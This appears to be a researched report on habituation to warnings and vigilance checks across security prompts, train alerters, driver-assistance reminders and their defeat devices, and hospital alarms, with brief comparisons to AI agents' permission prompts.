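Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Fog of Warnings* that people who routinely disregard everyday notifications may also be deeply habituated to security warnings they have never seen. To test this idea in an earlier online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) showed people a frequent notification unrelated to security, followed by a security warning that appeared only once. Habituation to the notification carried over to the warning, so people paid less attention to it and were less likely to heed it. The size of the effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notification. The researchers attribute the effect to generalization, the spread of a learned response to similar stimuli, rather than to fatigue.

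So when people must keep renewing authorization, counting how often they have seen a particular request understates how habituated they are to it. Even the first dangerous request a developer receives may go unread if it appears in the same kind of dialog box as a hundred harmless ones. A separate design for dangerous requests should help, provided that the software can identify them.

The same few researchers ran all of these scanner, mouse-tracking and field experiments, so the agreement among the results is weaker evidence than replication by an unrelated team would be. Some behavioral support comes from elsewhere. In work by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues include in their review, only 14% of online participants immediately noticed a change in a message's content after seeing the message many times in quick succession. In a follow-up study, showing the message more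 often cut the share who noticed to a third.

### From less attention to worse decisions

In a talk reported by Temple University (2017), Kirwan acknowledged that habituation isn't necessarily bad, since the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything. Vance and colleagues also acknowledge that people may look less at a familiar warning and still respond safely, because they recognize it and have already decided what to do. In their report on the five-day study, they describe attention as necessary but not sufficient for a secure response.

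The brain scans in the same report are good evidence that people process repeated warnings less, but poor evidence about whether those people could have done otherwise. Vance and colleagues go further than this evidence allows when they conclude that the root cause of habituation is "an obligatory neurobiological response, rather than willful carelessness". Kirwan and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition suppression varied with how often people expected a picture to recur, and one in which expectation mattered only if people were paying attention to the picture. A user who had decided that repeated warnings were not worth reading might therefore show much the same drop in brain activity as one who had tried to read them and failed.

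The field experiment recorded decisions, which the scans did not, and found that people chose worse after many repetitions. It cannot show that reduced attention was the reason. The team measured attention only in 15 people who had nothing to decide, not in the 102 people who made decisions, so nobody can check whether the students who looked least installed the most risky apps. The 2019 online experiment comes closer because it found both less attention and less adherence in a single study.

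Three weeks is also a short time compared with years of use, particularly for judging the changing message. The researchers introduced four new designs every four days to keep the message novel. With 16 designs, the students reached the last set on day 13, and the experiment ended on day 15, before they had to return to old designs. Despite the new designs, the odds that a student would refuse a risky app roughly halved, from 6.7 to 1 at the start to 3.2 to 1 at the end. If the odds kept halving every three weeks, adherence would fall to 55% in about the seventh week, so the changing design would have delayed the loss by about a month. But the decline might level off, as habituation often does, and the advantage could then last.

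The students also had far fewer messages to answer than many people who must keep renewing authorization. They saw five a day, about as many prompts as a European train driver must answer from a vigilance device in two and a half minutes. Since responses to frequent stimuli fade faster, a design that holds attention for weeks at five messages a day could stop working much sooner at hundreds a day.

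## Physiological studies and accident reports on train vigilance devices

In the 1970s, researchers in Marburg, Germany, began measuring how awake people had to be to keep responding to a train's vigilance device, and found that they could do it while very drowsy.

### One cycle of the device

The German Federal Railway's vigilance device, the Sifa, runs on the same 30-second cycle as the UIC device. *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) describes a lamp that lights after 30 seconds, followed by a horn and then the emergency brake. A brief release restarts the 30 seconds whether or not the lamp or horn has come on, so a driver who always releases early never sees the lamp.

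British trains allow more time. Mok (2024), in *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway*, gives the interval as 60 seconds, followed by about five seconds to respond. On American locomotives, moving the controls also resets the timer.

### Answering while half asleep

Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, observed drivers on an electric locomotive, tested trained and untrained people on a simulated device in the laboratory, and had people operate one while driving a car on monotonous roads. Their early results suggested that train drivers develop a "spontaneous and rhythmic" way of operating the device, which they can keep up even when their alertness is low.

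Peter and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, also interviewed about 50 train drivers. The drivers said that deep sleep at the controls was rare but drowsiness was fairly common. Some described drivers who closed their eyes, snored or let their heads drop, yet still released the pedal a few times before the horn sounded. New drivers learned to operate the device "instinctively" within days, and after several months it was second nature. On ordinary runs, most drivers released the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, even while concentrating on other work. At that pace, a driver would release the pedal 720 to 1,440 times on a four-hour run, although the device requires only about 480 releases.

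The interviews also suggested that an emergency stop was poor evidence that a driver had been asleep. Most of these stops happened during slow running and shunting, when drivers were too busy with other controls to attend to the pedal.

To measure alertness directly, the researchers used an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In a relaxed person with closed eyes, waves of 8 to 13 cycles per second are prominent. As the person becomes drowsy, these fade and slower waves of 3 to 7 cycles per second increase. Brief bursts of 12 to 14 cycles per second, called sleep spindles, accompany light sleep. Participants operated a Sifa pedal with their eyes closed in a dark, silent room, in sessions scheduled for 160 minutes.

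One participant's EEG showed long periods of low alertness, some close to light sleep, yet that person released the pedal at intervals well below 20 seconds and received no warnings. Another recording showed how this was possible. When the horn sounded during light sleep, fast waves appeared, followed by the waves of relaxed wakefulness. When the same person released the pedal unprompted, a similar pattern began shortly before the foot moved. Participants roused themselves briefly for each release, then often sank back into drowsiness for several seconds. A release is therefore good evidence that the driver was roused at that moment, but poor evidence of alertness in the ten seconds before or after.

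Peter and colleagues presented sample recordings without stating how many people they had tested, and they warned against general conclusions. They had designed the room to make people drowsy and given them nothing to do except operate the pedal. The recordings show that people can keep answering in this state, but not how often train drivers do. The car experiments are a little closer to real work. During monotonous night drives, even untrained people kept operating a simulated Sifa satisfactorily while their driving became markedly worse.

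The design of the signals helps to explain these results. Psychologists usually test vigilance with signals that are rare, random and hard to notice, so people miss them when their attention lapses. The Sifa's signals, by contrast, come at fixed intervals, so drivers can learn when a release is due, and an unmistakable horn rouses those who are late. The correct response is always the same movement, so drivers can make it without looking at the track. Peter and colleagues suggested that conditioning was involved, because the horn and the emergency brake are both unpleasant and a timely release prevents them. Random intervals would make it harder to respond in advance, but a drowsy driver could still wait for the horn and move a foot.

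### Simulator tests of habituation and fatigue

Habituation, unlike habit, should slow a driver's responses to alerts. Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024) looked for this slowing in *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*, a pilot study for the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railway regulator. They recruited nine experienced train drivers and analysed the results of eight. Each drove a simulated freight train for up to six hours.

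The researchers expected that engineers who were habituating to the alerter would respond to it more and more slowly, then speed up after hearing an unfamiliar sound. They played new tones during the run and compared responses to the alerter before and after them. The last response before a new tone took 3.52 seconds on average, and the first response after one took 3.75 seconds. This small difference was opposite to the prediction and could easily have been chance. Between one tone and the next, five of the eight engineers became quicker on average and three became slower.

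The study could have missed habituation for several reasons. The engineers were on an unfamiliar route with researchers watching, so they may have been unusually attentive. A computer meant to remind the experimenter of tasks made sounds that the engineers could hear over the radio, up to 13 times per person, and each unfamiliar sound could have restored their attention. The engineers had worked in the job for 17.5 years on average, so they may have habituated to alerters long before the study. Comparing responses within one session would not reveal that.

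Even a clear negative result would not contradict the Marburg studies, since the drowsy participants there also answered on time. Ozdemir and colleagues did not record brain activity, so they could not tell whether a prompt response came from an alert engineer. They cite a 2004 Italian study by Pasquini and colleagues of a driver who missed a stop signal despite a warning that required pressing a button. Many experienced drivers kept a finger on the button, ready to silence the warning, and pressed it without looking at the screen that explained the warning. Pasquini and colleagues blamed warnings that were usually uninformative or inaccurate, so learned distrust may have contributed alongside habit.

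Fatigue may still make drivers miss more prompts. In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues had 14 professional drivers supervise three automated runs in a simulator, where they only had to operate a deadman's handle and sound the horn at objects on the track. During the second run, they also did a demanding 55-minute memory task meant to tire them. They missed more prompts from the handle in the third run than in the first. The effect size was large, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 would mean that every change was an increase, but the p-value was 0.25, far above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result justifies testing missed prompts as a sign of fatigue in a larger study. Even if missed prompts prove useful on average, they would not identify a tired driver who misses none.

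### Red Oak and Hoxie

Shortly before 7 a.m. on 17 April 2011, a coal train ran into the back of a stationary maintenance train near Red Oak, Iowa, killing the coal train's engineer and conductor. At the coal train's low speed, its alerter went off after about two minutes without activity. This happened three times in the final 15 minutes. Each time, a light flashed for five seconds and an alarm sounded for another two or three before the engineer pressed the button to reset the alerter.

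In the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of BNSF Coal Train With the Rear End of Standing BNSF* (2012), investigators concluded that the engineer had most likely been asleep. The alarm may have roused him long enough to press the button but not long enough to control the train, and they compared such alarms to "snooze alarms". This conclusion rests on circumstantial evidence, including his irregular hours, medical condition and slow responses, because nobody measured his brain activity. The engineers in the simulator took less than four seconds on average to respond. They used different equipment in very different conditions, but the contrast suggests that an engineer's response time may be more informative than whether he responds.

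The Red Oak engineer also moved the throttle several times, the last time 1 minute 53 seconds before the collision. The alerter treated this routine movement as evidence of attention and restarted its timer, so the next alarm was still about seven seconds away when the trains met. The stationary train had been visible for about 43 seconds. After a collision at Macdona, Texas, in 2004, the NTSB reasoned that an engineer who was falling asleep could still make routine movements like these because they were so highly practised.

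It was more optimistic about repeated alarms after a head-on collision at Anding, Mississippi, in 2005. The train that passed a stop signal there had no alerter. An alerter would have gone off four or five times in four minutes, and the investigators thought an engineer was unlikely to reset it that often by reflex without becoming more aware. The Red Oak engineer answered only three alarms in 12 minutes, so his case does not disprove this. The Marburg recordings give more reason for doubt, because people there roused themselves several times a minute and still became drowsy between releases.

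Two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas, at 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, after the southbound train passed a stop signal. Both members of its crew died. The southbound locomotive had a switch that automatically sounded the horn in the sequence required at road crossings, and this automatic sequence reset the alerter. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) reports tests on another locomotive from the same series of 40. Every blast of the horn reset the alerter, although the engineer had started only the first one.

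The southbound engineer switched on the horn sequence nearly five minutes before the collision and let it run for about four. Without the horn sequence, the alerter could have sounded twice in that time, according to the FRA's preliminary findings. The Associated Press' *Automatic horn may be behind fatal Arkansas train crash* reports that the NTSB later estimated the crew would have received at least three warnings. The horn stopped 44 seconds before the collision, but the alerter's interval at that speed was 53 seconds.

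National Transportation Safety Board investigators concluded in *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* that both members of the southbound crew had fallen asleep. They listed the automatic horn as a contributing factor. Yet the engineer had moved the throttle once while the horn was sounding and switched the horn off after a crossing, less than a minute before the collision. He could evidently still do parts of his job while failing to respond to the signals. The FRA could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the accident, and Red Oak shows that an engineer might have silenced it and continued. Federal rules now require the engineer to move the horn handle for the horn to reset the alerter.

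Accident reports are a poor guide to how often alerters help, because investigators do not study the collisions that never happened. The NTSB cites an FRA working group that found lack of alertness to be a probable factor in nearly 30% of collisions over five years. About 70% of the locomotives in those collisions had alerters. Whether this is evidence against alerters depends on what share of all locomotives had them. If the share was also 70%, there would be no sign of a benefit. If it was 90%, and locomotives with and without alerters otherwise ran in similar conditions, those with alerters would have had such collisions at about a quarter of the rate of those without.

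The investigators also note that alerters stopped only four trains on a major freight railroad in the first half of 2006. That could mean engineers rarely became unresponsive, or that drowsy engineers nearly always managed to reset the device.

### Replies that require thought

The NTSB had recognized long before Red Oak that engineers could reset alerters by reflex. After a 1990 collision at Sugar Valley, Georgia, it concluded that the engineer could have silenced the alerter in his sleep. It asked the FRA to study better designs, and the FRA paid for two proposals to modify alerters so that a reflex could not reset them. The contractor stopped because it thought the market was too small. In 1999, the NTSB recommended a "cognitive alerter", which would require more than a reflex. It closed this recommendation in 2002 after deciding that no such device existed.

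That same year, Dattel, Popkin and Pollard (2002) reported a first test of the idea in *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers*. Four university students each completed a daytime session and a night session of up to eight hours. In one session they used a conventional alerter, and in the other they did a simple mental task instead. At night, students doing the mental task had their eyes closed less of the time. During the day, they reacted faster on a separate test of attention.

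These results are weak evidence for the new design. Each student used one device by day and the other at night, so any comparison of the devices at the same time of day was between different students. One unusually sleepy student could have produced much of the difference. One session also could not show whether the mental task would become automatic after months of practice, as the Sifa pedal did. Preventing that would require the correct answer to keep changing with something the driver needed to notice, as when railway staff point at a signal and call out what it shows.

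The FRA's 2012 rules require that at least three different commands can reset an alerter. The agency had argued that this would discourage engineers from repeating one action as a reflex, but engineers can still press the same button every time, as the Red Oak engineer did.

### Watching the driver's eyes

In 2016, a tram crash at Sandilands in Croydon, south London, killed seven people. The tram had a deadman's device built into the handle that controlled power and braking. Mok, drawing on the UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's report, writes that the driver lost consciousness while still pressing down on the handle, so the device did not stop the tram. The investigators noted that the tram, like most trams and trains, had nothing that could reliably detect a driver's "loss of awareness".

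UK tramways then began trials of the Guardian, which tracks the driver's face for signs of distraction or microsleep, a very brief episode of sleep. Camera systems in some cars work similarly. These monitors do not require an acknowledgement, so a driver cannot satisfy them with a practised movement of the hand or foot.

Mok proposes eye monitoring for British main-line trains as well. The system would detect a sleeping driver in two seconds. The existing device would take 65 seconds if its alarm failed to wake the driver. The two-second figure is a design estimate, not a trial result. Drivers would also have to accept being watched, and Mok cites an earlier study for the Scottish train operator ScotRail that raised concerns about intrusive cameras. Some drivers have resisted less intrusive devices. In 2013, two coal-train drivers in Australia disabled their vigilance device and read a newspaper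 while driving.

Detecting sleep would also fail to prevent many errors. Mok cites British research that linked 49% of incidents in which trains passed stop signals to drivers' attention and alertness, while another 4% involved drivers who were asleep or incapacitated. An eye monitor could catch some inattentive drivers, such as one looking down at a phone, but it would have more trouble with a driver who was looking straight at a signal while thinking about something else. Mok acknowledges that only brain activity would reveal some lapses of this kind.

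Eye monitors also raise false alarms. Aboukhalil (2006), in *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies*, tried to reduce them by pairing an infrared eyelid monitor with an ordinary alerter. He measured how engineers moved their heads in real cabs, tested the eyelid monitor on a bench, and built a computer simulation from the results. Sounding an alarm only when both devices indicated drowsiness cut false alarms to about a tenth, while missed cases rose by only a few percentage points.

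That rule could fail if an engineer dozed but kept moving the controls, because the alerter would register activity and cancel the eyelid monitor's warning. In the simulation, performance improved further when either device alone could raise the alarm at speeds below 25 mph. The Red Oak train was travelling at 23 mph when it hit the stationary train, so under this second rule closed eyes alone could have set off an alarm.

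## Vehicle and video data on steering-wheel reminders and defeat devices

Cars with partial automation steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. Their reminders to hold the wheel or watch the road, which drivers often call nags, serve much the same purpose as vigilance devices on trains. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) examined what people learn from these reminders by observing 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month.

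### From a message to a lockout

Autopilot at that time relied on a torque sensor in the steering wheel. This method works only if a turning force means a hand is on the wheel and a hand on the wheel means the driver is supervising, but neither is always true. A hand resting still on the wheel may produce too little force to register, and a knee can produce enough. A driver can also move the wheel with one hand while reading a phone held in the other. Drivers could also respond to a reminder by turning a small dial on the steering wheel or pressing a stalk beside it.

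If the car registered none of these for a while, it went through up to four stages:

- a grey icon of two hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a written request to turn the wheel slightly, all without sound, for up to about 15 seconds;
- a red icon, faster flashing and one short tone, for up to about 10 seconds;
- two short tones;
- a large red icon and a continuous tone, while the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

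The car sometimes skipped stages. In three cases it went straight from the silent message to the lockout stage.

Mueller and colleagues explain that designers start with mild warnings to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. Designers add sound because a driver who is looking elsewhere will not see a message. Slowing the car reduces the force of a possible collision and gives a driver who is ignoring the warnings a reason to respond.

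Drivers also dislike some stages more than others. In earlier research that Mueller and colleagues cite, many regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but lockouts far more unpleasant. These drivers have a strong reason to respond before a lockout but little reason to prevent the first reminder. The horn and emergency brake gave German train drivers a similar incentive.

### A month with Autopilot

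Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and their ages ranged from 25 to 58. After half an hour of instruction and an hour of training on the road, they used the test car as their own. Cameras recorded the driver, the car's display and the road ahead. Trained annotators reviewed the video frame by frame from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, noting where drivers had their hands, where they looked and what else they were doing.

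The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. They stopped 98% of these during the silent first stage, after three seconds on average. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of them ended in a lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
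| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |

First-stage reminders became 26% more frequent and escalations 64% less frequent. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time that drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as eating or using a phone, rose by nine points. By the fourth week, drivers who let go of the wheel after a reminder did so about a second sooner than in the first.

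Drivers spent nine percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulders but eight points less looking at the car's central display, so the time they spent watching the road can have changed only slightly.

The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards, because many of them looked at the display showing the message. The reminders had only a modest effect on how drivers held the wheel. Drivers had both hands off it 48% of the time in the ten seconds before a reminder and 35% in the ten seconds after.

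### Why escalations fell

An escalation only means that the car did not register an answer in time. Someone who looks up from a phone every few minutes to nudge the wheel causes none, so a manufacturer that counted escalations as lapses of attention would have reported an improvement of nearly two-thirds whether or not drivers had become more attentive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety led the research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), its president, David Harkey, blamed the training that the cars provide. He said that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

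In the first week, most reminders were false alarms, because four in five went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. By the fourth week, more than half went to drivers with both hands off. Multiplying these shares by the rates of first-stage reminders suggests that reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 52 to about 189 per 1,000 miles, far more than the 26% increase in reminders overall. These estimates are rough because annotators could not see the drivers' hands in nearly a fifth of the recordings.

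Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned to respond more quickly. First-stage reminders became about 0.4 seconds shorter after the first week, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long as before to put one back on. Some of the improvement may instead have come from learning how much force the sensor needed. Of the 46 escalations in which the annotators could see the driver's hands, 31 began with at least one hand on the wheel, as did eight of the nine lockouts in which the hands were visible. A driver who learned to push a little harder would have had fewer escalations without any change in attentiveness.

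The system may still have made the longest lapses rarer. Escalated reminders lasted 18 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel about a third of a mile. IIHS notes that longer lapses carry a higher risk of a crash, so replacing a few of them with many short ones could make driving safer. But short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value. The study did not measure crash risk, so it is unclear which effect was larger.

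Twelve of the 16 lockouts involved the same driver, who also became quicker to respond to them. The fall from nine to one may therefore reflect mainly what one person learned. Three of the four drivers who were locked out of Autopilot tried to switch it back on during the same trip, in two cases only two seconds later. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these drivers had not seen or had not understood the message saying that Autopilot was unavailable.

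The results are less precise than they look because the thousands of reminders analyzed came from only 14 people, some of whom received far more than others. The statistical model gave each driver a separate starting level but the same pattern of change, so the margins of error are too narrow if drivers changed in different ways. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and Tesla updated its software during the study. The annotators examined only the time around reminders, so they could not tell whether drivers became more distracted over whole journeys. Tesla has since added a cabin camera to its monitoring, so the exact rates may not apply to its cars today.

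### Distracted drivers with their hands on the wheel

A companion study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), covered more of each journey. It analysed highway driving above 25 mph by 29 people, each of whom had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system also used a torque sensor to issue reminders. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers compared people who drove before, between and after the updates.

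The ten people who drove between the updates show most clearly that drivers can hold the wheel continuously while doing something else, which a torque sensor can miss. With Pilot Assist on, they had at least one hand on the wheel 99.9% of the time in the first two weeks and all of the time in the last two. Yet the share of time they spent on distractions that needed their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone, rose from 7.4% to 24.7%. The later figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist.

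The first update made the automatic steering available on more stretches of road. The second made the reminders more insistent, adding a picture of hands on the wheel, a change from amber to red and faster tones. Even so, the nine people who drove after the second update were distracted 31.8% of the time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 33.7% in the last two, about twice as much as when they drove unaided. These figures come from nearly 26 hours of driving with the system. They do not show that stronger reminders increased distraction, because this group also drove more on highways and received training that emphasized the system's benefits.

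Drivers in all three groups chose when to use Pilot Assist, and some may have switched it on because they already wanted to do something else, such as eat. The system may therefore not have caused all of the distraction that occurred while it was on. The torque sensor would still miss this distraction, because it detects a hand on the wheel but not what else the driver is doing.

### Objects that answer for the driver

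A driver who nudges the wheel by habit still has to touch it, but a defeat device satisfies the reminder without the driver doing anything. One such product, the Autopilot Buddy, imitated the slight turning force of a hand, so that the car registered a driver holding the wheel when nobody was. According to the *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company marketed it as a "Tesla autopilot nag reduction device". NHTSA treated this as disabling a safety feature, and in June 2018 it told the company to stop selling the device in the United States and to certify within ten days that it had done so.

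The difference between habitual nudging and a defeat device matters most in an emergency. If a driver who nudges by habit falls asleep or faints, the nudges stop, the reminder escalates and the car slows down. A defeat device keeps sending the signal, so the car keeps going. The system is no longer fail-closed, although the driver may have wanted only to stop an annoying message. AI users who switch off permission prompts also give up a safeguard for convenience, but the software can record that they did. A defeat device that works leaves a record with no escalations or lockouts, which looks like good behavior.

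To fool camera monitoring, some Tesla owners now place an artificial face in front of the cabin camera, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving*. The face imitates a head turned towards the road, whereas earlier devices imitated a hand on the wheel.

### The recall and later investigations

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot found that drivers had crashed while satisfying Tesla's checks, and it led to a recall in December 2023. In 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with automation that placed few limits on where and how people could use it.

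The investigation also found a problem with using the wheel to acknowledge reminders. A slight turning force confirmed that the driver was present, but a stronger one was treated as the driver taking over and switched off automatic steering while leaving automatic speed control on. In 55 crashes, drivers appeared to have switched off automatic steering without realizing it, and 43 of these crashes happened less than five seconds later. NHTSA did not report how many of the drivers had been answering a reminder. Other makers' systems paused steering assistance when the driver steered, then resumed it without further action from the driver.

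Tesla's remedy was a software update that made reminders larger on some models and checked drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic controls off the highway. It also suspended drivers for one week if the system had repeatedly forced them out of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that nearly 99% of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had received the update by January 2026.

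The regulator soon questioned whether the update was enough. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla that May, lists 20 crashes of updated cars, including nine in which the car hit something in its path. We can't tell from this count whether the update reduced the risk without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA's engineers also tested the old and new software with the cabin camera obscured, and could find no difference in when the warnings began. If the update made the car warn inattentive drivers earlier, it did so only when the camera had a clear view.

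That inquiry covered Autopilot but not Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. Full Self-Driving can also change lanes and obey traffic signals, but it still needs constant supervision. By September 2026, NBC News had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos in a letter to the US transportation secretary. He asked whether the regulator had tested Tesla's safeguards when something blocked the camera or when hats or sunglasses interfered with it.

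Seventeen of the videos dated from 2026. The videos show that monitoring can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many other drivers were asleep or how many were attentive. NBC also found 13 cases in which drivers in California had been fined. *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that one Californian owner admitted sleeping and explained that the system had improved, which is over-reliance rather than habituation to reminders.

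Two federal investigations of Full Self-Driving were also open, but they concerned the car's abilities more than the driver's attention. One covered 3.2 million cars and examined whether the system recognized poor visibility and warned drivers about it. The other covered 2.9 million and followed a series of crashes and more than 50 reports of traffic violations.

Tesla appears to have reduced its reminders. SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* reports a claim by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that version 14.3.3 of Full Self-Driving reminds drivers less. This could mean that the camera has eliminated many false alarms like those that drivers in the Tesla study received while holding the wheel, or that the car now allows longer lapses in attention. Telling which is true would require measuring attention independently of the reminders.

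A crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 may show a more serious failure. A Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but they had not independently confirmed that the system was active. If the car's data support his account, the monitoring neither woke him nor stopped the car in time.

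Other jurisdictions include attention checks in their vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in September 2024, requires driver-assistance systems of this kind to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. In the European Union, the General Safety Regulation has required a distraction warning in new car models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025 that also included checks of hands and gaze. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues described the US regulator's guidance on the design of driver-assistance displays and controls as almost a decade out of date. By then, IIHS had begun publishing its own safety ratings.

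### What a gaze camera can prove

A torque sensor gives fair evidence that a person or object is exerting force on the wheel. A camera can also detect closed eyes or a head turned towards a phone, so it gives better evidence of wakefulness and some evidence of attention. It could have caught some of the distracted Volvo drivers whose hands never left the wheel. But Mueller and colleagues point out that no car on the market can determine what its driver is thinking. Eye monitors on trains have the same limit.

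Cameras also have trouble in the dark and with sunglasses. In the Tesla study, trained annotators could not determine where the driver was looking in 1,229 of the 3,786 recordings of first-stage reminders, or nearly a third. This illustrates how often ordinary driving conditions can hide a driver's eyes, though the researchers did not test Tesla's own camera, whose error rate may differ. The designer must decide what the car should do when it cannot tell where the driver is looking. If it falls back on the torque sensor, a driver can return to the weaker check by putting on dark glasses. If it warns everyone whose eyes it cannot see, many attentive drivers will get false alarms.

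Neither IIHS study tested whether gaze monitoring reduces distraction. Such a test would need to compare drivers in the same car with the camera checks on and off, and record where they looked throughout the journey. Counting the car's warnings would repeat the mistake of counting escalations, because drivers could learn how long they can look away before a warning and glance up just in time.

Even then, a glance at the road would be more useful than a slight turn of the wheel, which tells the driver nothing about traffic, because looking up gives them at least a chance to notice a stopped lorry. How much the glance helps depends on how long it lasts and how long the driver had been looking away. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting reminders earlier, escalating them faster and taking account of how many the driver has recently received. They had not tested these changes, which would leave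 drivers less time to use a phone between responses.

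## Hospital recordings and logs of ignored alarms and alerts

Hospital staff work with two kinds of warning that resemble those in cars and locomotives. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range, and a nurse is supposed to check on the patient. A prescribing alert appears on a clinician's screen when a drug may interact badly with another or cause an allergic reaction, and the clinician must either change the order or override the alert. Nothing stops if nobody answers a monitor alarm, so these alarms are not fail-closed. The prescribing alert is much closer to an AI agent's permission prompt, because it interrupts an action until a person makes a decision. The main difference is that the software has already flagged the order as risky, whereas a permission prompt may appear for a routine command.

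### An alarm every eight minutes

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. That is about one every eight minutes, or one every four minutes for a nurse with two patients.

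Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 audible alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They checked each alarm against the recorded heart signals and, where necessary, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false. Two of them rated the same 300 alarms and agreed on 95%. A single patient produced 45% of all the alarms, mostly because the monitor had trouble detecting that patient's weak heart signal. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

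Some alarms were much more reliable than others. Only 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for one kind of slow rhythm. Even true alarms seldom called for treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected the problem by itself, there were about 3,500 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. Only 168 were true, and only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds, the guideline's threshold for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening emergencies. A nurse who ignored all these alarms would have been right more than 99% of the time by that standard, but would have missed all 12 emergencies.

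Emergencies are rare, so many false alarms are likely, as the base-rate calculation predicts, but better equipment and settings could have prevented a large share of them. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one of the seven signals the monitor was recording showed a heartbeat. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the messages about the patient's known irregular rhythm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues measured the alarms nurses were exposed to but not how nurses responded.

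### Filming nurses' responses

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured nurses' responses to alarms by filming them at a children's hospital in 2012 and 2013. They used up to six small cameras in patients' rooms and recorded 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients, half in intensive care and half on a general ward.

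Researchers reviewed the alarms on video and classed each as actionable or non-actionable. An actionable alarm described the patient's condition correctly and either led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have done so but staff missed or misread it. Otherwise, an alarm that nurses wrongly ignored would have counted as non-actionable. By this definition, 87% of alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward were non-actionable.

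The researchers then timed how long nurses took to come into the room or look through a window or door after potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was there. The table groups these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 90% answered within |
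|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
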